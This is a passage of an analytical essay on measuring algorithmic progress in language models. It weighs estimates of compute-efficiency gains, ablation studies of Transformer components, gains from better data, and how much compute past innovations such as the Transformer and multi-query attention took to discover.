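$N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how fast better methods shrink the two parts of the loss. Dividing each by its exponent turns it into a growth rate for effective model size or effective data. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so the rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

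$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{a/\alpha + b/\beta}$$

The preferred fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The 22,000 figure comes from extending this kind of trend from 2014 to 2023, although later writers often attach it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and say they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000. Errors in the doubling time also compound. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190, and one of 4.5 months gives about 17 million.

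The method also treats gains as roughly the same at every scale. To estimate the Transformer's contribution, the team assumed that it lowers the reducible loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. This corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP (interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6 at 10²² FLOP. Assuming a fixed percentage almost guarantees similar gains at the two budgets, so their similarity is not evidence that the Transformer's actual gain barely changed with scale.

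Ho and colleagues tried versions of the formula in which the exponents differ or change over time. These versions predicted results left out of the fit about as well as the preferred version did. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether the gains came from a steady flow of new inventions or from a few inventions whose gains grew as compute budgets rose.

### Later estimates of the yearly rate

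Epoch AI's newsletter compares this 2024 estimate with 2025 estimates by Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker; and a second team led by Ho. The 2025 estimates include some gains from training after the main run, which the 2024 estimate excludes.

| Estimate | Central gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2–40 |
| Second Ho team, main method | 6 | 2–50 |
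| Second Ho team, direct comparisons of models | 10 | 2–400 |
| Second Ho team, simpler regression | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher | 20 | 2–200 |

The ranges are of different kinds, and the one in the first row is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data. Even the central values imply very different total gains. Over nine years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 20,000-fold, and a tenfold yearly gain compounds to a billionfold.

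The newsletter's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, guesses that the current rate is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He also notes that such rates look suspicious. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, came out nearly six years after GPT-2 and has a fairly similar design, but a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient.

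Parker Whitfill has raised a more basic objection. The 2024 method assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. If developers with better methods tend to use more or less compute than others, the estimate will be wrong. For example, if people publish results for a small model only when its method is unusually good, the small models in the dataset will seem closer in performance to the large ones than small models usually are. The 2024 method will then underestimate how much extra compute helps, and so overestimate how much compute any improvement over time was worth.

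The bias could make the estimate too high or too low. But according to the newsletter, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. If that refers to the exponential rate, efficiency would triple every nine years instead of every year, leaving almost no growth to explain. The newsletter's author calls the objection potentially devastating to his own paper.

### Sorting innovations into two kinds

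Sanderson and colleagues studied individual innovations instead of the total efficiency gain. They classified each of seven well-known innovations as compute-dependent or compute-independent. Ideally, this involves comparing the new method with the old one at two levels of compute to see whether the benefit grows. But they took most of their estimates from published papers, which seldom report such a comparison.

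They classified the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. (Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.) They classified layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size, rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating the numbers that represent it, and FlashAttention does the ordinary attention calculation while moving less data in and out of a chip's memory.

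They estimate that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain. The lower figure is the translation result of at least 20 described earlier. The upper figure comes from comparing a larger Transformer, trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, with an ensemble of convolutional models that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 52 times as much. The difference between the two figures isn't good evidence that the gain grows with scale, because an ensemble uses much more compute to get a slightly better translation. The evidence for that growth came from other work, mainly Droppo and Elibol's on speech.

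Similar problems affect the other labels. The upper estimate of 11 for mixture-of-experts models is the ratio of the GPU-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to those used to train DeepSeek-V3, but the two models were also trained on different chips and differ in many other ways. Multi-query attention saves memory, not training compute. The estimate for layer normalisation comes from an LSTM that needed 60% as many training steps with it as without it. Researchers who classify innovations in hindsight also know which ones became standard in large models, and this can influence their classifications.

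Sanderson and colleagues ran their own tests on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, although the full-size version needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning. They measured each gain by how many steps the modified model took to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared the two at the best loss it did reach. They left out mixture-of-experts models, which were too hard to build at this size.

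| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper's main reported gain, about 3.5 for the three compute-independent changes, holds only for the smaller model. The gain falls to 1.8 at the larger size, so even these changes depended on scale in the tests. The effects of the two compute-dependent changes moved in the expected direction, but neither change became beneficial.

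We can conclude little from either trend. With the same number of steps, the larger model used only about twice as much compute, a very narrow range for detecting an effect of scale. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, so its 6% gain at the smaller size roughly indicates the noise. The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. At the larger size it reached a loss of 3.418, well below the unmodified model's 3.542, so by the paper's own definition its gain should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. Multi-query attention shows the same inconsistency, by a smaller margin.

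### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to account for the 22,000-fold gain, but their figures have changed since the paper first circulated. MIT FutureTech's linkpost, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, summarises an early version in which two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of the gain at 2025 compute levels. Early commentary quotes total gains of 6,930-fold or about 20,000-fold. In the current version, the two changes account for 88% of a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels.

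They began with ablations on a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one modern component at a time for an older alternative. For each swap, they adjusted the learning rate and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

The largest single gain was 1.87×, from normalising the signals before each operation instead of after it. AdamW, the standard rule for adjusting parameters during training, gained 1.67× over the older and simpler SGD. Rotary embeddings gained 1.44× over the position encoding in the original Transformer, and SwiGLU, a gated activation function, gained 1.17×. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than a 5% difference.

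These gains did not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" by reverting four components: the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they report only 1.33 times. From the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. They suggest that modern components suit one another, so replacing one with its older version reduces efficiency by more than that component really contributed.

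How far the combined gain falls short of the product of the single gains depends heavily on how the gains are measured. The single gains come from individual training runs, while the figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual runs give a gain of 2.7 for the four components together, not far below the predicted 3.55, and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. In the tests by Sanderson and colleagues, the combined gain was 3.48, close to the product of the three single gains, 3.65. Combined gains seem to fall short of the product, but perhaps by a quarter or less rather than nearly two thirds.

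Either way, the gains at this scale are far too small to explain the total. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied their 7.9 by estimates from other research: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The result is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023

They attribute the missing factor to gains that grow with compute. To test this, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and fitted scaling curves to the results. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the total gain of 3,360, which is the product of three factors: 352 for the switch to an early Transformer, 3.7 for the better split of compute, and 2.6 for all scale-invariant gains. They divide the credit by comparing logarithms,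 so that two tenfold gains would each count for half of a hundredfold total. The switch to the Transformer then accounts for 72% of the gain and the better split for 16%, which together make up the 88%.

The total of 3,360 is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000, but the agreement is weaker than this suggests because the two estimates divide the gain differently. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20% of the logarithmic gain to the Transformer, compared with 72% in this reconstruction. Gundlach and colleagues say that Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with a 60-fold gain, close to their own estimate of 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. However, Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold, and the 61-fold gain mentioned in their paper comes from an earlier study of translation by Hernandez and Brown.

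The yearly rates are not quite comparable either, because they cover different lengths of time. Gundlach and colleagues give a gain of 2.1 times per year for their 3,360-fold total and 2.83 times per year for the older 22,000-fold estimate. The first rate corresponds to about 11 years of progress and the second to only 9.6. Over 9.6 years, their total would mean a gain of 2.3 times per year.

The extrapolation is also very long. The models were trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP or a little more. The fits start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, so they cover little more than one order of magnitude of compute, and the extrapolation extends them by about five more.

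In their sensitivity analysis, they changed the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they kept the curve at its measured height at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they kept the coefficient fixed instead. The second range is less informative because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured losses.

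An error of 25%, which amounts to about 0.0065 in either exponent, is quite possible. The statistical uncertainty of the fits is at most 0.001, but the paper acknowledges that tuning and data matter more. It compares its Transformer exponent of 0.093 with those of Porian and colleagues, which ranged from 0.092 to 0.106 depending on the set-up. That range is about twice as wide as the 0.0065 error.

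The share from scale-dependent changes varies much less than the total gain. With the scale-invariant part fixed at 2.6, the share is about 85% for a total of 485 and about 91% for a total of 35,860. So even if the total is wrong by a factor of ten, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

But the share depends on which gains are counted and how they are classified. The 88% leaves out data and tokenizers, because the authors thought the estimates for both were too uncertain, and it counts mixture-of-experts models as a scale-invariant gain of 2. One estimate described earlier was 7 at 10²² FLOP, which would raise the total to about 12,000. Moving mixture-of-experts models to the scale-dependent group would raise that group's share to about 97%. The third factor also seems to combine the 2 for mixture-of-experts models with the 1.33 for newer components. With 2.7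 in place of 1.33, the total would roughly double.

Even the gain from the newer components may depend on scale. The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.089 for the Retro version. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as negligible, although it is several times larger than the uncertainty they report for the fits. If the difference is real and persists as compute increases, the gain from these components would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between 10¹⁶ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is much smaller than 352, but larger than the 1.33 they measured.

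### How well the team tuned the LSTM

The factor of 352 depends on the LSTM's curve, which researchers have scrutinized much less than the Transformer's. If the larger LSTMs performed worse than they could have, their curve would be too shallow and the Transformer's gain would seem to grow faster than it does.

Gundlach and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes and fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and improved more slowly. Turning off dropout, a standard part of older LSTM recipes, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so they left it off.

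Some doubts remain because the learning-rate tests stopped at a width of 256, while the largest LSTMs were 384 wide. The team therefore had to extrapolate the learning rate for the models that most affect the slope. The LSTM recipe also passed the training signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have made it harder for the LSTMs to learn connections over longer distances. On the other hand, longer passages would probably have widened the Transformers' lead. Every model read passages of only 128 tokens, and in the OpenAI experiments described earlier, Transformers pulled ahead after about the first 100 tokens.

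The authors accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes. As a precedent, they note that researchers long believed SGD was much worse than AdamW for training Transformers, until later work found settings that made it nearly as good. They also found very little research on how LSTMs scale, and they point out that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well.

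Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where AI researchers often debate such work, raised other objections to the early version of the paper. They were responding to a repost of Beren Millidge's essay on data. One thought it suspicious that a few small experiments could account for nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain. Another pointed out that the nanoGPT project had made a model of 124 million parameters about ten times as efficient with much the same improvements, whereas the paper reported a 3- to 4-fold gain for a model of about 3 million parameters.

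The second objection matters more because it suggests that the supposedly scale-invariant changes also help more in larger models. But the informal comparison doesn't establish that both projects made the same changes, and Sanderson and colleagues found that similar changes helped less in the larger model they tested.

One of the paper's co-authors replied in the same discussion that the results would be interesting even if the total were ten times too high or too low, because much of the measured gain would still depend on scale, and rates of progress would therefore still depend on the baseline. Both conclusions require only a modest difference between the exponents. This is a fair defence of the general point, but not of the 88%, which depends on the size of that difference.

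There is less dispute that the remaining changes to the learning algorithm have been modest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the same forum, counts them as the Transformer "plus another maybe 10×" since 2018. But the post relies largely on Gundlach's paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Better data as the main source

Millidge argues instead that much of the rapid recent progress that forecasters call algorithmic came from better data. Developers used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages, but they now use carefully chosen and partly synthetic text that closely matches the tasks they want a model to do, including benchmark tasks.

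His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model from Alibaba. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better, which he attributes almost entirely to its data. He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell training data, each have revenue of around a billion dollars. These are arguments from examples, and no outsider can separate the effect of Qwen3's better data from the effect of its larger quantity of data and compute.

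Some of Ho and colleagues' own results seem to support him. They attributed 16.8% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data and only 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters. But their approach can't distinguish better data from methods that learn more from the same data. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, small changes to the fitting procedure also sometimes reversed which of the two shares was larger.

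The two explanations also concern different measurements. Gundlach's team trained every model on the same text and compared losses, so their experiments could not detect a gain from better data. Ho's total comes from predicting Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, where training on mathematics and multiple-choice questions may help little. Better data more plausibly explains the later, faster rates, which come partly from benchmark scores. It also fits the newsletter's observation that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A scale-dependent method can't explain that improvement, since its gain would have stayed the same.

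Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the change in architecture or the change in data helps more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment from September 2026 that did nearly this. The experimenters took one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a model whose developers published their full training method. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered.

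They trained models on combinations of datasets and training recipes, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7.

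The two gains don't multiply. Their product is 44, but changing both at once gave a yearly gain of 1.57, or a factor of about 15 over six years. A developer who had already switched to the new data would gain only a factor of about 1.25 from the new recipe. In the other order, the recipe gives a factor of 3.7 and the data a further factor of about 4. The data contributes more in either order, but the margin is much smaller when the recipe changes first.

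The experimenters describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the shortfall, since effects on scores can add up even when the equivalent amounts of compute do not multiply.

Gundlach's team allowed a factor of 3 for data in its small-scale total. Multiplying the total of 3,360 by that factor would lower the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88% to about 78%, and using 12 instead would lower it to about 68%. The 68% figure is only illustrative because it combines a gain on benchmarks with gains in loss and covers two extra years.

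### What a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP could miss

The comparison between data and model recipes leaves out the changes with the best evidence for gains that grow with compute. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so the comparison can't measure the gain from switching to Transformers. It also can't measure the gain from correcting Kaplan's mistaken rule for model size, because the experimenters chose the best model size for every combination of recipes. Near 10¹⁹ FLOP, following that rule would have made almost no difference anyway. The changes they list between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 do not include mixture-of-experts layers.

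The gain of 3.7 is therefore more comparable to the gain Gundlach's team found from the newer components of the Transformer (1.33 or 2.7, depending on the method) than to their factor of 352. The two experiments broadly agree that such refinements bring small gains in small models.

Some of those refinements could still be worth much more in large models. Suppose a change's gain doubles with every hundredfold increase in compute. If its gain is 1.1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in benchmark scores, it would be about 12 at 10²⁶. The experimenters trained at five compute budgets, so they could in principle have detected such a trend below 10¹⁹ FLOP, but their results may have been too noisy. One recipe, GPT-NeoX, did better than GPT-2 at the smaller budgets and worse at the largest, and they suspect that this reversal was noise.

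Other refinements prevent failures that small runs rarely have. Long training runs of very large models can become unstable, with sudden jumps in the size of the parameter updates, and several of OLMo-2's changes to normalisation are meant to prevent this. Such a change saves little or no compute in a small run that would have finished anyway, but in a large run that would have failed without it, the older method can't reach the same result, so the gain has no finite value. The experimenters think the main contribution of model research in this period was making larger amounts of compute usable.

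The experiment also limited every model to 2,048 tokens at a time, so methods that reduce the compute needed for long contexts could provide little benefit.

The gain from data may also depend on scale, though the direction is unclear. The experimenters suggest that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model can learn from nearly everything. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute would have to repeat it many times. Both effects would make the gain from filtering shrink as compute grows.

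Dataset size has the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses about 210 billion, which would take 23 passes over OpenWebText, so its disadvantage against a larger dataset would probably grow. The experimenters expect the Pile, a broad 2020 collection, to eventually overtake OpenWebText because it is larger, although it did worse in their tests.

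Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that compared datasets at larger compute budgets, between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP. In that study, Li and colleagues claim a tenfold efficiency gain for their new dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Better data thus still seems to give a substantial gain at up to a thousand times the compute of the 2026 experiment, although this is well short of a frontier training run.

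## How much compute past discoveries took

An improvement first found using a few chips may help most in very large training runs. To learn how much compute it took to find past improvements, researchers have to add up the compute used for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

### Thirty-six innovations traced to their papers

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. He started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models whose developers had described their training in detail. He selected methods that these models and their predecessors used, including ideas their developers cited as inspiration, rather than the methods other researchers cited most often.

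For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained for ablations. He also recorded the paper's hardware capacity, the number of operations per second its chips could perform. The two can differ enormously, as they do for methods that split training across many chips. Such a method gives mathematically the same result as training without the split, so a few training steps are enough to test it, but the test needs many chips. One such method took negligible total compute but used hardware with the capacity of about 480 Nvidia H100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, and most of those nine were methods of this kind.

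The table counts how many of the 36 would fit under different limits on total compute, using Barnett's estimates.

| Limit (FLOP) | Innovations within it | Examples added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 11 | Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens |
| 10²⁰ | 14 | Transformer, AdamW, rotary embeddings |
| 10²¹ | 18 | SwiGLU, FlashAttention |
| 10²² | 24 | Grouped-query attention, removal of duplicate text |
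| 10²³ | 29 | Llama 3's scaling laws |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | Chinchilla's scaling laws, DeepSeek's mixture of experts, multi-token prediction |

The largest estimate is 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, for the multi-token prediction experiments by Gloeckle and colleagues. The 36 estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 0.3% of the estimated compute for Grok 4. That much compute would cost around $1.5 million at the prices in the Grok 4 estimate, about $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP.

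At least one of the estimates looks incomplete. Barnett estimates that the Chinchilla experiments took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, but training the Chinchilla model itself, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate evidently includes the smaller runs used to establish the scaling law but not the large run that demonstrated it. Including the large run would not change the table, because the total would still be below 10²⁴ FLOP.

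### Would limits on compute have stopped them?

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. About half the innovations would still have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 (a little over 10²¹ FLOP), and about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s.

The hardware result is less certain because 13 of the 36 innovations have no hardware figure. Of the 23 that do, 13 used hardware less powerful than eight H100s. The missing figures are mostly for the bigger projects, including nine of the eleven innovations that took more than 6 × 10²² FLOP.

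However, a limit on the number of chips does not limit how long they can run. At the speed implied by the Grok 4 estimate, eight H100s would do about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. 33 of the 36 innovations would fit within that total, though some of the methods for splitting work across chips would need more than eight.

The result for total compute depends heavily on how old the innovations are. Eight of the 36 date from 2024, and all eight exceeded the GPT-2 limit. A method for balancing the load between experts took the least compute of the eight, at 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the other seven took at least 6.6 × 10²² FLOP each. Academic groups produced seven of the 36 innovations but only one of the eight from 2024, which took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP.

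Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the increase.

If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation among those requiring non-negligible compute would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett thinks compute limits at that level might slow progress. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. At these rates, the share of a frontier run's compute needed for a typical innovation's experiments halves each year.

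Experiments may have grown because researchers had used up the ideas that can be shown to work in small models, or because they had more compute available and used it, even though they could have reached the same conclusions with less. Barnett's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they measure the compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. He expects researchers under a strict compute limit to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to ideas that need less compute.

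The multi-token prediction experiments took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP in total. In their main comparison of model sizes, one run of the largest model took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so running it with both the new objective and the old one took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, under 4% of the total. A researcher who only wanted to know whether the larger models benefited could have used far less compute than the whole project did, but would still have needed much more than GPT-2 took.

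### The dispute over the largest advances

Josephson claims that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which goes further than Barnett's figures. He attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain in compute efficiency to compute-dependent advances, mainly the Transformer and its derivatives.

Critics replied that researchers had found his three main examples, the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and multi-query attention, with about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, which is roughly five hours on one H100. The critics accept that gains can grow with scale, but argue that a researcher may be able to discover such a gain, and perhaps predict its growth, from small experiments.

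The underlying paper does not contradict them. Sanderson and colleagues allow that discoveries can be made in small experiments, so their labels are not evidence about how much compute a discovery takes.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the original Transformer paper, largely supports the critics. Its base model trained in 12 hours and its big model in three and a half days, both on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The paper estimates the training compute at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the big one. Both estimates are probably too high, since they imply that the chips ran at about 90% of their peak speed throughout, and real training rarely gets much above half. Barnett estimates that all the paper's models, including ablations, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in less than a day.

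The Transformer's base model beat the best earlier system at translating English to German, scoring 27.3 to 26.36 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations. From English to French, it scored 38.1, below all the earlier systems in the comparison, though each of those had used at least 30 times as much compute. The big model, trained with about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, beat the best translation systems of its day on both language pairs.

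The critics' figure is somewhat too low for mixture-of-experts models. Vaswani and colleagues list the training compute for one such model, a translation model from earlier in 2017 built on a recurrent network, as 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for German and 1.2 × 10²⁰ for French. That was enough to make it useful, since it scored higher than Google's main neural translation system in both languages with slightly less compute. The mixture-of-experts idea is much older, and Sanderson and colleagues trace it to 1991.

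DeepSeek's version, by contrast, took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP of experiments, a thousand times as much as the French model of 2017. Barnett counts this later version because DeepSeek-V3 uses it, and does not list the 2017 work. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether it covers the invention of mixture-of-experts models or the development of the form used today.

Although 10¹⁹ FLOP is less than a ten-millionth of Grok 4's estimated compute, it was not tiny by the standards of translation research in 2017. The Transformer's strongest rival in English-to-French translation, the convolutional ensemble mentioned earlier, took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 30 times as much as all the experiments in the Transformer paper. A single model from that ensemble took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than four times as much as those experiments.

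A student with one modern chip could find the next Transformer if the amount of compute needed to recognize a good idea stays fixed over time. But if researchers have already found most of what they can learn from small models, the next discovery may need experiments that use within a factor of 10 or 100 of the compute at the current frontier, as the Transformer did in its time. The decline in low-compute innovations in Barnett's list is consistent with the second possibility, but the growing supply of compute could also have caused it.

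The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Josephson, replying to Tom Davidson, says that experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s are probably enough to identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant frontier runs. A hundred H100s do about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a week, which is less than most of the 2024 innovations took and about one fifteen-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The dispute is then about whether discovery takes roughly 10¹⁹ or 10²² FLOP, both far less than a frontier run uses.

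### Multi-query attention

Josephson cites multi-query attention as an example of a compute-dependent advance, but it was found on small models, and developers came to value it later.

A Transformer's attention has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, every head computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. How well the current token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of that earlier token's value the head uses. During training the whole text is known, so the chip can process all positions at once. When the model generates text, it produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip has to reload the stored keys and values of everything written so far. The chip can easily spend more time loading this data from memory than calculating.

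Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed that each head keep its own queries but that all heads share one set of keys and values. With $h$ heads, this makes the stored keys and values $h$ times smaller. He also worked out how the benefit depends on the size of the model. Leaving out constant factors, the memory traffic for each arithmetic operation during writing is

$$\frac{n}{d} + \frac{1}{b} \quad \text{with ordinary attention, and} \quad \frac{1}{d} + \frac{n}{dh} + \frac{1}{b} \quad \text{with shared keys and values}$$

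where $n$ is the length of the text, $d$ the width of the model and $b$ the number of texts it processes at once. A developer can shrink $1/b$ by serving more users together. The term $n/d$ is harder to reduce, and it grows as texts get longer. Sharing the keys and values divides it by the number of heads.

Shazeer tested this on a translation model with 211 million parameters and a language model with 192 million. Each took two or three hours to train on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP for the language model and somewhat less for the translation model, which supports the critics' figure for a single run. Training all 14 models whose quality he reports would have taken roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

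The benefit was obvious even at that size. The time the translation model needed to write a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a twelvefold speed-up, while training time barely changed. Quality was slightly worse. The language model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next word, rose from 29.9 to 30.2, which corresponds to a 0.3% increase in loss. By the rule of Kaplan's team that 22% more compute makes up for a 1% higher loss, recovering the lost quality would take about 6% more training compute.

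The twelvefold speed-up is hard to reconcile with Josephson's view that the benefits did not appear in small models with spare memory. Adoption was more likely slow because few people in 2019 were running language models for large numbers of users, so generating text quickly mattered less than it does now.

Larger models and longer texts then made the stored keys and values a serious problem. Take a hypothetical model with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each, reading 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention has to store

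$$2 \times 80 \times 64 \times 128 \times 2 \times 100{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes}$$

or about 260 gigabytes for a single user, several times the memory of one H100. With shared keys and values it is about 4 gigabytes. The same calculation for the text that Shazeer's translation model wrote, 128 tokens long, gives about 3 megabytes. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Google's PaLM and the open models Falcon and StarCoder all adopted multi-query attention.

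Anyone could have done this arithmetic in 2019 without training a large model, but developers needed larger experiments to check whether the small loss of quality would stay small. Those experiments led to a different design. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own keys and values. It reports quality close to that of ordinary attention and speed close to that of multi-query attention. Barnett estimates that its experiments took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, around 20 times the rough total for Shazeer's.

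Ainslie and colleagues also showed that developers can convert existing models to the new forms of attention instead of training from scratch, using 5% of the original pretraining compute. For a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, the conversion would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, far more than the discovery took. DeepSeek later developed multi-head latent attention, another way of shrinking the stored keys and values, with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP of experiments.

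The compute used on this problem rose more than a thousandfold in under five years, although the main idea came from models that would each cost a few dollars to train at today's prices. This history is better evidence that refining an idea takes a lot of compute than that discovering one does.

### What Sutskever and Amodei say

AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that convinced many researchers of the value of neural networks, took two graphics chips to train. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create it and later co-founded OpenAI, pointed this out in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He added that no experiment in the 2017 Transformer paper used more than 64 chips, and estimated that 64 chips from that year would equal about two of today's.

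The Transformer paper easily supports his claim. It used eight chips that, by Barnett's hardware figures, together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

Sutskever thinks researchers need some compute to prove an idea, but not the largest amount available. He thinks much more compute does help in building the best system, especially when all the companies use similar methods. He also said that too little compute held back some researchers in the 1990s. Their small demonstrations convinced nobody, he said, but larger computers might have shown that their ideas were viable.

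Patel objected that the Transformer did not become famous at once, and that people built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a smaller company with 50 ideas could tell which was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that his company, Safe Superintelligence, had enough compute to convince itself and others.

He has an obvious interest in that answer, because his company had raised 3 billion dollars, much less than its main rivals, and its prospects depend on research not needing the most compute. He argued that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in funding, because rivals spend heavily on serving customers and divide their research among many projects. His account of AlexNet and the Transformer depends less on his judgment, because the published record confirms that they used a small number of chips.

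Dario Amodei's remark that gains are mostly around 1.2x and only occasionally around 10x concerns more ordinary work. In the passage Josephson quotes, he says every frontier company regularly finds many such improvements, but he doesn't say how much compute it takes to find them. If gains multiplied perfectly, 13 gains of 1.2x would be worth slightly more than one of 10x, but in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

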